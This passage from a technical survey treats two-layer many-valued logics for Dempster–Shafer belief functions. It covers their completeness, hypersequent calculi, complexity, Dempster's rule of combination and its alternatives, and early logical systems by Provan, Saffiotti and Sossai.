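Every axiom of FB(MEL, Ł) has the value 1 under every belief function, and modus ponens preserves the value 1, so the logic is sound. Dubois and colleagues prove completeness for finite sets of premises: if a P-formula has the value 1 under every belief function that gives all the premises the value 1, then it has a proof from those premises.

### From an unprovable formula to a belief function

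To prove this, we start with a formula that has no proof from the premises and construct a belief function as a counterexample. Take the formula

(Bp ∧ Bq) → B(p∧q),

without any premises. The outer ∧ is the minimum, so the formula would impose the minimum rule for necessity measures on all belief functions. Since it is not valid, a sound system cannot prove it.

We first replace each atom PΦ with a new propositional variable and leave the outer connectives as they are. Since Bφ is short for P□φ, the example becomes (v₁∧v₂)→v₃, where v₁ stands for P□p, v₂ for P□q and v₃ for P□(p∧q). This is an ordinary Łukasiewicz formula, but it no longer shows how the three atoms are related. It therefore allows v₁ and v₂ to have the value 1 while v₃ has the value 0, although any belief function that gives p and q the value 1 also gives p∧q the value 1.

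We restore this information by translating every instance of the axioms FP0 to FP3 in the same way and adding the results as premises. These premises imply, for example, that v₃ is at least v₁ + v₂ − 1, so v₁, v₂ and v₃ cannot be 1, 1 and 0. A formula has a proof in FB(MEL, Ł) exactly when its translation has a proof in Łukasiewicz logic from the translated premises and axioms.

There are infinitely many axiom instances, because each MEL formula has infinitely many equivalent forms. But with finitely many propositional variables, there are only finitely many MEL formulas up to equivalence, so we can choose one representative of each equivalence class. FP0 and FP1 ensure that equivalent formulas have the same probability, so we need only the finitely many instances about representatives. With two variables there are 32,768 representatives. FP1 and FP3 each have an instance for every ordered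 pair of them, which makes more than two billion instances in all.

We now use the completeness of Łukasiewicz logic itself, which Alan Rose and J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1958 and C. C. Chang soon proved again algebraically. This completeness result covers all finite sets of premises. Since the translated formula has no proof, some assignment of truth values gives all the premises the value 1 and the formula a lower value. In the example, one such assignment has v₁ = v₂ = 0.5 and v₃ = 0.

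Finally, we obtain a belief function from these truth values. Let μ(Φ) be the value of the variable that replaced PΦ. Because the translated axioms have the value 1, μ is a probability on MEL formulas. FP0 gives theorems probability 1, FP2 gives μ(¬Φ) = 1 − μ(Φ), and FP3 gives additivity. Łukasiewicz addition caps sums at 1, but this does not affect additivity. If Φ and Ψ are incompatible, then Ψ implies ¬Φ, so μ(Ψ) is at most 1 − μ(Φ) and μ(Φ) + μ(Ψ) is at most 1. If they overlap, we can split them into incompatible parts.

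Since μ is a probability on MEL formulas, μ(□φ) is a belief function. The mass of a set E is the value of the variable for Σ_E, the formula that is true only on E. In the example, a suitable assignment gives 0.5 to each of the variables for Mod(p) and Mod(q), and 0 to the others. The original formula has the value 0.5 under this mass function, which appeared among the first examples.

The method depends little on the details of MEL. It needs an inner logic with finitely many formulas up to equivalence, an outer logic that is complete for finite sets of premises, and laws for the measure that the outer logic can express. In 2014, Petr Cintula and Carles Noguera published a general completeness theorem for two-layer logics of uncertainty. Godo, Hájek and Esteva had used S5 to meet the first requirement, since it has only finitely many non-equivalent formulas in a given finite set of variables.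 But *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* points out that other normal modal logics would work equally well, because the boxes in a belief logic are never nested.

### Infinite sets of premises

Łukasiewicz logic is not complete for infinite sets of premises, and the belief logic inherits this limitation. Let (Bp)ⁿ stand for Bp & … & Bp with n copies of Bp. If the belief in p is 1 − d, then (Bp)ⁿ has the value max(0, 1 − nd), which falls to 0 as n grows unless d is 0. Now take the premises

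Bq → (Bp)ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The premises are all completely true only if p has belief 1 or q has belief 0. The formula ¬Bq ∨ Bp therefore follows from them, but it cannot be proved from them. A proof would use only finitely many of the premises, say those up to n = N. The mass function that puts 1/2 on {w₁}, 1/(2N) on Ω and the rest on Mod(p) makes all of these completely true. But it gives q belief 1/2 and p belief 1 − 1/(2N), so ¬Bq ∨ Bp is not completely true.

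There are two known ways to close this gap. The first is Franco Montagna's infinitary rule, which derives ¬A∨C from the infinitely many formulas A→Cⁿ. This makes the missing proof possible, but the proof is infinite, so nobody can check it line by line. The second is to allow truth values that differ from 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. If the belief in p is 1 − ε, with ε infinitesimal, then (Bp)ⁿ stays above 1/2 for every n. A belief of 1/2 in q then satisfies all the premises and provides a counterexample to ¬Bq ∨ Bp, which therefore no longer follows from them.

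Truth constants make the problem less serious. With them, the premises n·Bel(p) ≥ n − 1 from the logic of inequalities become (1 − 1/n) → Bp. Together they still do not prove Bp, but they prove r → Bp for every rational r below 1. Hájek showed that in Rational Pavelka logic the least upper bound of the degrees provable for a formula always equals the greatest lower bound of its values in the models of the premises, so proofs can come arbitrarily close to the correct degree even when they cannot reach it.

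The restriction to finitely many propositional variables matters less, because a finite set of premises mentions only finitely many variables and one can choose the frame to suit the problem. Baldi and colleagues do this in their work on probability, fixing a finite set of variables for each claim they prove.

### Best lower bounds

FB(MEL, RPL), the version with truth constants, can derive the best lower bound on a belief from finitely many premises. Dubois and colleagues doubted this, but their completeness theorem implies it. Another of Hájek's results, which they cite, leads to the same conclusion. Given finitely many premises in Rational Pavelka logic, the lowest value r that a formula A can have is rational, and r→A itself is provable, not just its approximations. The translation into Łukasiewicz logic extends this result to belief.

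Their doubt makes more sense as a question about whether a simple rule can find these bounds. Graded modus ponens cannot find the bound of 1/2 in the earlier example, where three statements a, b and c are each believed to degree at least 2/3 and ψ means that at least two of them are true. A derivation of this bound uses monotonicity for two propositions twice:

1. Bel(a∨b) ≥ Bel(a) + Bel(b) − Bel(a∧b).
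2. Bel(a∨b∨c) ≥ Bel(a∨b) + Bel(c) − Bel((a∨b)∧c).
3. Bel(a∧b) and Bel((a∨b)∧c) are both at most Bel(ψ), because a∧b and (a∨b)∧c each entail ψ.
4. 1 ≥ Bel(a) + Bel(b) + Bel(c) − 2·Bel(ψ), from lines 1 to 3.
5. Bel(ψ) ≥ 1/2, because the three beliefs add up to at least 2.

Each step is easy to check, but the derivation uses the belief in a∨b, which appears in neither the premises nor the conclusion, so someone looking for a proof has to think of it. In possibilistic logic, by contrast, repeated use of one simple rule is enough.

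### Translating inequalities into many-valued formulas

Baldi and colleagues' translations between the logic of linear inequalities and Łukasiewicz logic need the connective △ because an inequality can only be true or false.

If x is the belief in p, the inequality 5·Bel(p) ≥ 4 holds exactly when 5x − 3 is at least 1. By McNaughton's theorem, some Łukasiewicz formula has the value 5x − 3, cut off at 0 and 1. If p has belief 0.8, the formula is completely true. If p has belief 0.7, the formula and its negation both have the value 0.5, although the inequality is false and its negation is true. Putting △ in front of the formula changes its value from 0.5 to 0, after which negation and implication behave as in classical logic. The same method works for any linear inequality with integer coefficients.

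In practice there is often a simpler formula than the one from McNaughton's theorem. To express that rain is exactly twice as likely as snow, *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* subtracts the likelihood of snow from that of rain and compares the difference with the likelihood of snow. The same idea improves on the earlier formula for "φ is believed at least twice as much as ψ", which was inaccurate when the belief in ψ exceeded 0.5. The formula

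△(Bψ → (Bφ ⊖ Bψ))

has the value 1 if Bel(φ) ≥ 2·Bel(ψ) and 0 otherwise, without any exceptions.

In the other direction, the value of a Łukasiewicz formula is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, each cut off at 0 and 1. The formula is completely true if all the linear functions in at least one minimum are at least 1. Its translation is therefore a disjunction of conjunctions of linear inequalities. For example, Bp→Bq becomes Bel(q) − Bel(p) ≥ 0. Formulas with △ can also produce strict inequalities. For example, ¬△(Bp→Bq) becomes Bel(q) − Bel(p) < 0.

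Baldi and colleagues expected similar translations to exist for belief functions. Their argument carries over without change because it relies only on the atoms having values between 0 and 1, not on the additivity of probability. According to *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, Bílková and colleagues have proved the corresponding equivalence for belief functions based on contradictory information.

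To handle polynomial inequalities, Baldi and colleagues add a connective that multiplies truth values. They obtain a simple but indirect finite axiomatisation of the logic of polynomial inequalities for probability by translating it into the extended logic.

### Hypersequents

The axiom systems so far are compact, but they offer little guidance for finding proofs. To prove A by modus ponens, one must find a formula C and prove both C and C→A. Gerhard Gentzen's sequent calculi reduce this guesswork in classical logic by building a formula from its parts. A sequent relates a list of formulas on the left to a list on the right. A hypersequent is a list of sequents, separated by vertical bars, that is true if at least one of them is. Arnon Avron and Garrel Pottinger introduced hypersequents independently.

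In *Sequent and Hypersequent Calculi for Abelian and Łukasiewicz Logics*, Metcalfe, Olivetti and Gabbay gave the first calculi of this kind for Łukasiewicz logic. They embedded it in abelian logic, whose truth values have no upper or lower limit, so the calculi can add values without cutting off the sums at 0 and 1.

Baldi and colleagues extended a later version of the calculus to probability. Let the shortfall of a formula be 1 minus its truth value. The sequent Γ ⪯ Δ means that the shortfalls on the left add up to at least as much as those on the right. With ≺ in place of ⪯, the left-hand total must be strictly greater. Repeated formulas count repeatedly, and the constant ⊥ has a shortfall of 1. For example,

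Pp, P(p→q) ⪯ Pq

means that the doubt about q is no greater than the doubts about p and p→q together, as in graded modus ponens. The inequality 5·P(p) ≥ 4 becomes ⊥ ⪯ Pp, Pp, Pp, Pp, Pp, because it requires five times the shortfall of Pp to be at most 1.

The following three rules give an idea of the calculus. G stands for any further sequents in the hypersequent.

- Splitting: from G | Γ₁, Γ₂ ⪯ Δ₁, Δ₂ infer G | Γ₁ ⪯ Δ₁ | Γ₂ ⪯ Δ₂.
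- Generalisation: from φ₁, …, φₙ ⪯ ψ₁, …, ψₘ infer Pφ₁, …, Pφₙ ⪯ Pψ₁, …, Pψₘ.
- Resolution: from G | Γ ⪯ Δ and G | Δ ≺ Γ infer G.

Splitting is sound because if the sum of two inequalities holds, at least one of them must hold. Resolution removes a sequent that contradicts another.

Generalisation connects the two layers. In a single world, every inner formula is true or false, so its shortfall is 0 or 1. The sequent p, p→q ⪯ q therefore means that the left side has at least as many false formulas as the right, which is true in every world. Averaging over the worlds gives the sequent about probabilities.

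The rule applies only to single sequents. In every world p is either true or false, so the hypersequent ⪯ p | p ⪯ ⊥ is valid. If the rule also applied to hypersequents, we could conclude that every proposition has probability 1 or 0.

Baldi and colleagues prove that the calculus is complete for conclusions from finitely many sequents. They also use it to give a new proof that the axioms for linear inequalities are complete. They translate inequalities into hypersequents and check that the axioms can reproduce each step of a hypersequent proof. This version of the translation does not need △, because ≺ and the vertical bar already express negation and disjunction.

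However, the calculus is not analytic. In an analytic calculus, every formula in the premises of a rule appears in its conclusion, so one can search for a proof by working backwards from the desired result. Resolution violates this condition because Γ and Δ disappear. Pure Łukasiewicz logic can do without resolution if we only want to prove valid formulas. Wei (2024), in *Approximate Completeness of Hypersequent Calculus for First-Order Łukasiewicz Logic*, proves this by breaking a hypersequent down until only atoms remain and then applying Farkas's lemma to the resulting inequalities. But in the completeness proof for the probability calculus, the laws of probability act as extra premises, and using them requires resolution. Baldi and colleagues called it a crucially important open question whether an analytic version exists.

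Because of its quantifiers, first-order Łukasiewicz logic has a set of valid formulas that is not recursively enumerable, so no ordinary proof system can prove exactly those formulas. Wei shows that the hypersequent calculus can prove an approximation of each valid formula, with an error of 1/n for any n.

### A calculus for belief

Baldi and colleagues left belief functions for future work, and Dubois and colleagues give only an axiom system. We cannot simply replace P by B in the probability calculus. The sequent

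p∨¬p, p∧¬p ⪯ p, ¬p

is valid, since exactly one formula is false on each side in every world. On the coastal observer's evidence, however, the shortfalls of the corresponding belief statements are 0 and 1 on the left, and 0.2 and 1 on the right. The left-hand total is now smaller, so generalisation is not sound for belief.

Using MEL as the inner logic and applying generalisation to boxed formulas should solve this. A MEL formula is true or false on each focal set, so we can average over focal sets, weighted by their masses, instead of over worlds. The inner calculus would then need rules for the box. These could be the sequent □φ₁, …, □φₙ ⪯ □ψ whenever φ₁, …, φₙ classically entail ψ, which covers axiom K and necessitation, and □⊥ ⪯ ⊥ for axiom D. The completeness proof for probability requires the inner calculus to derive every theorem of the inner logic, and these additions appear to be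 enough for MEL. Baldi and colleagues expected their method to work for a much wider range of two-layer logics, as long as the outer logic already has a hypersequent calculus.

Such a calculus would make the best bound for the three statements much easier to prove. The sequent

□a, □b, □c ⪯ □ψ, □ψ

is true on every focal set: if "at least two are true" is not known, then at least two of the three statements are not known. Generalisation gives Ba, Bb, Bc ⪯ Bψ, Bψ. The shortfalls on the left add up to at most 1, so the belief in ψ is at least 1/2. By the duality theorem of linear programming, we can obtain every best bound from consistent premises of this kind from a single valid sequent, with the right number of copies of each formula and perhaps of ⊥. Finding those numbers, however, amounts to solving the linear programming problem.

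### Complexity

Although Łukasiewicz logic has infinitely many truth values, its validity problem is coNP-complete, as it is for classical propositional logic. Metcalfe and colleagues credit this result to Daniele Mundici, who published it in 1987. Because the problem is in coNP, every invalid formula has a short counterexample that one can check quickly. According to Baldi and colleagues, Petr Hájek and Sauro Tulipani found in 2001 that satisfiability remains NP-complete when probability is added to Łukasiewicz logic.

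*Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* extends Hájek and Tulipani's method to two belief logics for contradictory information, for which validity is coNP-complete. To look for a counterexample, one replaces the belief atoms with variables and breaks down the outer formula into a system of linear inequalities. For example, A→C has a value of at most i, where i is less than 1, if there is a number j such that A is at least 1 − i + j and C is at most j. The connective △ requires a choice between cases, because its value jumps from 0 to 1, but a certificate only has to specify one successful choice.

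The values must also come from a belief function, which adds an unknown weight for each possible state of knowledge. For a formula with m literals (variables or negated variables, which are independent of each other in these logics), there are 2^(2ᵐ) − 1 such states. But as in the logic of inequalities, a small model is enough. If the formula has n belief atoms and the first stage produced k inequalities, at most k + n + 1 weights need to be positive. Each of the corresponding states needs at most 2n + 1 worlds, one to start with and up to two for each atom to preserve the evidence for and against it.

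The same argument works for FB(MEL, Ł), where one world is enough to show that a proposition is not known. Validity is therefore in coNP, and it is coNP-hard because Bφ is valid exactly when φ is a classical tautology. Unless NP equals coNP, no proof system with proofs checkable in polynomial time has polynomial-size proofs of all valid formulas.

The complexity seems to rise if the outer layer has modal operators. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2025) describes a robot that fetches the right item from a warehouse with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. An agent does not know whether the light is on and has no probability for it. In the paper's logic, the box takes the lowest value among the situations the agent considers possible, so □P(the robot fetches the right item) has the value 0.2. The diamond takes the highest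 value, 0.8.

This logic puts the box outside the probability, which produces a lower probability, whereas P□φ has the box inside, which produces a belief function. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár's language also includes products of truth values and allows boxes within boxes. They prove that consequence at a single world is PSPACE-complete for the full language if each world has access to only finitely many others. Without this condition, they prove the same result for a restricted part of the language. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than both NP and coNP.

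## Combining evidence inside a logic

The logics described so far reason about one mass function at a time. Suppose someone who has taken both the observer's and the clerk's reports into account believes p to degree 0.8 and p→q to degree 0.7. These logics can prove only that the belief in q is at least 0.5, because the premises don't specify how the two sources are related. If the sources are independent, Dempster's rule of combination gives a belief in q of exactly 0.56.

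### Multiplying masses

Dempster's rule turns two mass functions, m₁ and m₂, into a third. It pairs every focal set A of m₁ with every focal set B of m₂, multiplies their masses, and gives the product to the intersection of A and B. If several pairs have the same intersection E, their products add up:

m₁₂(E) = Σ over pairs with A∩B = E of m₁(A)·m₂(B).

This is the unnormalised form of Dempster's rule. When two sets have no world in common, the product of their masses goes to the empty set. The total mass K on the empty set is the degree of conflict. The usual, normalised form discards this mass and divides all the others by 1 − K. The result is undefined if K = 1.

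In terms of formulas, the rule multiplies masses and conjoins the formulas that describe the focal sets, as Destercke (2019), in *Belief functions and Boolean things*, summarises it. For the observer and the clerk, there are four pairs:

| | Clerk: p→q (0.7) | Clerk: Ω (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Observer: p (0.8) | p∧q, 0.56 | p, 0.24 |
| Observer: Ω (0.2) | p→q, 0.14 | Ω, 0.06 |

In the first cell, the conjunction of p and p→q is equivalent to p∧q, the only focal set that entails q, so Bel(q) = 0.56. The beliefs in p and p→q are still 0.8 and 0.7, and there is no conflict to remove.

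Now suppose that a passenger, reliable with probability 0.5, reports that the ferry ran. The three sources can't all be reliable, so the product 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28 goes to the empty set. Normalisation divides the other masses by 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. Belief in q drops to 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39, and belief in ¬q rises to about 0.31. Belief in the storm also falls, from 0.8 to about 0.72, although the passenger said nothing about the weather. This is reasonable because at least one of the three sources must be unreliable, and it might be the observer.

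### What independence means

The rule multiplies masses because it assumes that the sources' reliabilities are independent. Learning that the observer was reliable must not change the probability that the clerk was. The propositions they assert, about storms and cancellations, may well depend on each other.

Without assuming independence, let x be the probability that the observer and the clerk are both reliable. The masses on p∧q, p, p→q and Ω are then x, 0.8 − x, 0.7 − x and x − 0.5. None of these can be negative, so x can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and Bel(q) equals x. The value 0.5 is the lower bound from the earlier logics, reached when the two sources are never both unreliable. Assuming independence fixes x at 0.56.

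If the dependence between sources is known, one can use the correct joint probabilities instead of multiplying the individual ones. *Combination of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) gives an example from Shafer. One source supports a statement to degree 0.8, and another supports its negation to degree 0.99. When the second source is unreliable, the first is also unreliable in nine cases out of ten. Under independence, the combined belief in the statement would be about 0.04. With the actual dependence it is 0.005, because the first source is rarely reliable when the second is not.

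How sources of evidence depend on each other is usually unknown. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* argues that one can justify assuming independence only by analogy with other situations where the assumption worked well. When independence is doubtful, the paper recommends the least specific combination among those with the least conflict.

Treating overlapping sources as independent can overstate belief. Two independent observers who each support p to degree 0.8 produce a combined belief of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. But if the second observer only repeats the first, the belief should stay at 0.8. Denœux (2007) introduced a "cautious rule" for such cases in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies of Evidence*. The rule is idempotent, so combining a mass function with itself changes nothing.

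### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, criticised normalisation with an example of two doctors who disagree. In the version that Frittella (2022) presents, a patient has exactly one of the diseases a, b and c. One doctor gives mass 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b. The other gives 0.9 to c and 0.1 to b. Their diagnoses agree only on b, where the product of the masses is 0.01. The remaining 0.99 is conflict. Normalisation divides 0.01 by 0.01, so the combined belief in b is 1, even though both doctors considered b unlikely.

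The rule has a good defence. In Pichon's account, which follows Shafer, each source sends a coded message, and we know only the probabilities of the codes. If both messages are reliable, the sources can't have used a pair of codes that would make the messages contradict each other. We should therefore condition on the remaining pairs, and normalisation is just this ordinary step in probability theory. The first doctor's evidence completely rules out c and the second's completely rules out a, so if both are reliable, b is the only disease left, however unlikely it seemed at first.

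This defence depends on the assumption that both doctors are certainly reliable. Suppose instead that each is independently reliable with probability 0.9, so that 0.1 of each doctor's mass goes to the whole frame. The combined beliefs are then about 0.41 in a, 0.41 in c and 0.13 in b. With a reliability of 0.99, the belief in b is still only 0.40. A very small doubt about the doctors therefore removes the certainty in b, which suggests that the example is mainly a warning against assigning a mass of exactly 0 to possibilities that one can't really exclude. The result can also depend heavily on reliabilities that are hard to estimate.

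Another way to handle conflict is Dubois and Prade's rule. As Pichon describes it, a contradiction between two sets is a sign that one of the sources is wrong, so the product of their masses goes to the union of the sets instead of being discarded. For the doctors, this puts 0.81 on {a, c}, 0.09 on {a, b}, 0.09 on {b, c} and 0.01 on {b}. However, the rule is not associative, so the result for three or more sources can depend on the order of combination. Pichon also suggests a threshold for tolerable conflict, below which normalisation is safe and above which one should drop the assumption that all the sources are reliable.

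Smets's transferable belief model uses the unnormalised rule, which leaves the mass from conflicting evidence on the empty set. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) justifies this rule by the principle of least commitment, that we should not believe anything more strongly than the evidence requires. Mass on the empty set can be interpreted as a sign that the true answer may be missing from the frame. This makes sense when the frame is a list of diseases, but in a logic the frame contains every truth assignment to the variables, so the mass can only mean that something is wrong with the evidence.

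### Why the rule is not a formula

In the belief logics, a model is one mass function, and formulas describe the beliefs it determines. But Dempster's rule relates three mass functions: the observer's, the clerk's and the combined one. So with a single operator B, we can't state that the observer has no evidence about the ferry but the combined evidence supports a cancellation to degree 0.56.

Combination changes the model rather than drawing an inference about it, so we can't treat it as adding premises either. In these logics, more premises never remove a conclusion. If 0.8→Bp is a premise, it remains provable whatever we add, but the passenger's report lowered the belief in p to 0.72. Repeating a premise also doesn't change what follows, whereas combining the observer's evidence with itself raises the belief in p to 0.96.

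We could solve this problem by giving each body of evidence its own operator, but combining the evidence would still require multiplication. Every Łukasiewicz formula has a piecewise linear value, so none has the value xy for all x and y. Adding truth constants does not let us express the general law. We can multiply 0.8 by 0.7 by hand and add 0.56→Bq as a premise, but then the arithmetic happens outside the logic.

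Given a connective for products, the unnormalised rule becomes surprisingly simple. The commonality of a set E is the total mass of the focal sets that contain E. In terms of knowledge, it is the probability that the evidence leaves every world in E possible. A world remains possible after combination exactly when both sources leave it possible, so for independent sources

commonality₁₂(E) = commonality₁(E) · commonality₂(E).

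Pichon gives this equation as an alternative form of the rule. For the world w₂, where the storm hit and the ferry ran, the observer's commonality is 1 and the clerk's is 0.3. Their product, 0.3, equals the sum of the combined masses 0.24 and 0.06 on the two sets that contain w₂.

MEL can express "every world in E is possible" as a conjunction of formulas ◇σ_w, one for each world w in E. With two propositional variables, a logic with three probability operators and a product connective could therefore state the unnormalised rule in fifteen equivalences, one for each non-empty set of worlds E. It would have to drop axiom D for the combined evidence, because the rule can give mass to the empty set.

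### Product connectives

In their 2003 article, Godo and colleagues used ŁΠ½, an outer logic that combines Łukasiewicz logic with product logic and contains such a connective. It has a conjunction with the value xy and an implication, written →Π here, whose value is y/x if x is greater than y and 1 otherwise.

Division is enough to express Dempster's rule of conditioning, the special case of combination where one source is completely certain. The formula

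¬B¬ψ →Π (B(ψ→φ) ⊖ B¬ψ)

has exactly the value of the belief in φ after learning ψ, provided that the belief in ¬ψ is less than 1. For example, take the combined evidence of the observer and the clerk, and suppose we learn for certain that the ferry ran. With ¬q for ψ and p for φ, the formula has the value (0.8 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.55. The belief in the storm falls this far because a storm would probably have led to a cancellation.

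This is only a partial treatment of combination, because a logic with one belief operator can't refer to two uncertain sources separately. But the updated belief does become the truth value of a formula, and that formula can appear in proofs like any other.

*An Interpretation of Belief Functions by means of a Probabilistic Multi-modal Logic* (Dambreville, 2018) derives a rule of combination from a modal logic with several operators. It treats independence in terms of entropy. Among all joint distributions that preserve each source's masses, the product has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least about how the sources interact. Dambreville also requires contradictory combinations to have probability 0. When the sources do not conflict, the resulting rule is the same as Dempster's.

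When sources conflict, the two rules can give very different results. In the example with the passenger, only one distribution meets Dambreville's requirements. Under that distribution, exactly one source is unreliable in every case: the observer with probability 0.2, the clerk with 0.3 and the passenger with 0.5. The beliefs in p, p→q and ¬q stay at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, whereas Dempster's rule lowers all three. If the passenger were any more reliable, no distribution would meet the requirements, and none does for Zadeh's doctors. Dambreville's rule treats such sources as incompatible and does not combine them.

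### Keeping track of assumptions

In most of the early systems, the formulas record what the sources assert, and a separate procedure outside the language combines the evidence and calculates the degrees of belief. These systems attach degrees to formulas but have no formulas about degrees. Dubois and colleagues mention work by Philippe Chatalic, Dubois and Prade from 1987 as an early study of how degrees of belief spread through a set of Boolean formulas. The calculation of 0.56 from an uncertain fact and an uncertain conditional is a small example of this problem.

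Provan, in *A Logical Interpretation of Dempster Shafer Theory, with Application to Visual Recognition*, which dates from around 1990, separates the logical part of the calculation from the numerical part. In the storm example, let R₁ be the assumption that the observer is reliable and R₂ the assumption that the clerk is. The evidence then consists of two certain rules:

- R₁ → p
- R₂∧p → q

The system first finds which sets of assumptions are enough to prove each statement. For q, the only minimal set is {R₁, R₂}. Provan describes such sets with "support clauses". Combining new evidence by Dempster's rule corresponds to updating these clauses, which requires no numbers.

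The last step is to calculate the belief from the probabilities, and one can't simply add up the probabilities of the different sets. Suppose a harbour pilot, reliable with probability 0.5, also asserts p→q. Now {R₁, R₂} and {R₁, R₃} both prove q, where R₃ means the pilot is reliable. Their probabilities are 0.56 and 0.4, but both sets require the observer to be reliable. The correct belief is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.68, whereas treating the two proofs as independent would give about 0.74. Provan points out that engineers solve the same problem when they calculate whether a network with unreliable links still connects two points, so their algorithms also work for belief functions.

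The system handles contradictions similarly, recording each set of assumptions that can't all be true as a "nogood". In the passenger example, the assumptions that the observer, the clerk and the passenger are each reliable form a nogood. Conditioning on the event that no nogood's assumptions are all true has the same effect as normalisation.

*Combining Symbolic and Numeric Approaches to Uncertainty Management* describes a similar system, in which each assumption carries part of a mass function. It notes that postponing the arithmetic lets one change a source's reliability and see how the beliefs change without repeating the logical work.

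Provan tested his approach on a program called VICTORS, which looks for puppets with seven or more parts in a picture of overlapping rectangles. Without degrees of belief, the program found every interpretation that fitted the rules but could not rank them. Adding belief functions let it pick out the best ones. The pictures were artificial, so the test gives little evidence of how well the approach works on real images.

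The implementation accepts only Horn clauses, which are rules with at most one positive conclusion, because other clauses slow it down considerably. It could not accept a source's report that "the ferry is either cancelled or late." The system also cannot reason from statements about belief, such as the premise that p is believed more than q.

### Numbers attached to sentences

*Using Dempster-Shafer Theory in Knowledge Representation* (Saffiotti 1990) treats combination as an operation on a database. A "belief base" stores a mass function over propositions and has three commands. Empty creates a base with all the mass on the tautology. Tell takes a sentence and two numbers, one for the evidence that it is true and one for the evidence that it is false, and combines this evidence with the base by Dempster's rule. Ask returns the belief in a sentence and in its negation.

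In one of Saffiotti's examples, a user adds two statements to a knowledge base: that all dogs are animals, with belief 0.9 for and 0 against, and that Alex is a dog, with 0.7 for and 0.1 against. Asking whether Alex is an animal returns 0.63 for and 0 against. The evidence that Alex is not a dog doesn't count against Alex being an animal, since Alex could be another kind of animal.

The sentences can come from first-order logic or from any other language with a suitable account of meaning, including one that describes what different agents believe. This is a considerable gain over the propositional systems. If all the numbers are 0 or 1, a belief base follows the underlying logic. But Tell is correct only if the new evidence is distinct from what the base already contains, and the user has to ensure this because the system can't check it.

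Another example shows how much the results depend on the choice of sentences. The base contains the rules that birds fly unless they are exceptional and that penguins are birds that don't fly, and it supports "nothing is exceptional" to degree 0.8. Tweety and Cippy are birds, so the belief that each one flies is 0.8. When the user adds that Tweety is a penguin, Saffiotti reports that the belief that Tweety flies falls to 0 and the belief that Cippy flies stays at 0.8. But Tweety is now an exception, which contradicts "nothing is exceptional". By his definitions, the whole mass of 0.8 should therefore go to the empty set, and after normalisation the belief that Cippy flies should also be 0. The reported result requires a separate uncertain assumption for each bird.

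*A Belief-Function Logic* (Saffiotti, 1992) developed the idea into a logic called BFL. Its formulas have the form F:[a, b], where F is a first-order sentence, a is the belief in F, and 1 − b is the belief in its negation. The observer's evidence becomes p:[0.8, 1] and the clerk's becomes (p→q):[0.7, 1]. Many properties of first-order logic carry over to such formulas. However, the numbers are labels on whole sentences, so the language has no formula for "p is believed more than q" or "the belief in p or the belief in q is at least 0.6". *The Belief Calculus and Uncertain Reasoning* (Hsia, 1990) also reformulated the theory as a system of logical inference, to avoid set notation.

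### A logic for a robot's sensors

Claudio Sossai's logic, also called BFL, extends classical logic and has probability and possibility as special cases. According to Dubois and colleagues, its language can express that the belief in a Boolean formula is at least some number α, and can encode the unnormalised form of Dempster's rule, which allows positive mass on contradictions.

Sossai's group used this logic to locate a mobile robot. They needed such a general logic because probability suits some kinds of sensor data and possibility theory suits others, as Sossai, Bison and Chemello (2001) explain in *Fusion of symbolic knowledge and uncertain information in robotics*. The system has a set of logical propositions for each place in the robot's environment. It uses these propositions and the partial evidence from each sensor to calculate the belief that the robot is there.

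*Sequent calculus and data fusion* (2001), by the same authors, builds a related system on possibilistic logic alone. A robot moves through an approximately known office, using a map of places and the connections between them. For each place, a proof system generates a function that the robot uses at every moment to calculate the necessity that it is there. Several runs with a real robot gave adequate results. These runs are some of the best evidence that a logic of combination can be useful in practice, although they concern a single task.

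Dubois and colleagues complain that all of these early formalisms, including Sossai's, have limited expressive power because their syntax leaves out the modal side of belief functions. None of them has a counterpart to P(□p∨□¬p), the probability that the evidence settles whether the storm hit. The logic that Dubois and colleagues propose can express this probability but has no rule of combination. So far, no logic has both a rich language for belief and a good way to combine evidence.

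### The cost of combination

Combining two mass functions is easy if they have few focal sets, since the work is roughly proportional to the number of pairs of focal sets. Combining many sources is harder because each source that is either reliable or uninformative can double the number of cases, so twenty such sources can produce about a million. Saffiotti notes that the time needed to answer a query can grow exponentially with the number of Tell commands.

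Pekka Orponen proved in 1990 that combining evidence with Dempster's rule is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as counting the truth assignments that satisfy a formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

Suppose, for example, that n independent sources are each reliable with probability 1/2, and that each one, if reliable, rules out some of the possibilities. All 2ⁿ combinations of reliable and unreliable sources are equally probable, so the degree of conflict is the number of groups of sources that together rule out every possibility, divided by 2ⁿ. Multiplying the degree of conflict by 2ⁿ therefore gives the number of these groups, and counting them is a known #P-complete problem.

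Deciding whether an inequality about beliefs is satisfiable is only NP-complete, because one small model is enough to show satisfiability. One small model is not enough for combining evidence, because every consistent case contributes to the answer.

Pichon nevertheless thinks the amount of computation is rarely a problem in practice. If each source supports or opposes a single possibility, the time grows only linearly with the size of the frame. *Using Hierarchies to Efficiently Combine Evidence with Dempster's Rule of Combination* studies an efficient algorithm by Shafer and Logan for evidence with a hierarchical structure, and proves that one can quickly check whether a body of evidence has this structure. One can also estimate a single belief by random sampling. For the ferry, we would repeatedly draw which sources are reliable, discard the draws where their statements conflict, and count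 how often the statements in the remaining draws entail q. This is slow when conflict is high, because most draws are discarded. In a logic, the frame also doubles in size with every new variable, so even an algorithm that is linear in the size of the frame may be too slow.

### Merging evidence world by world

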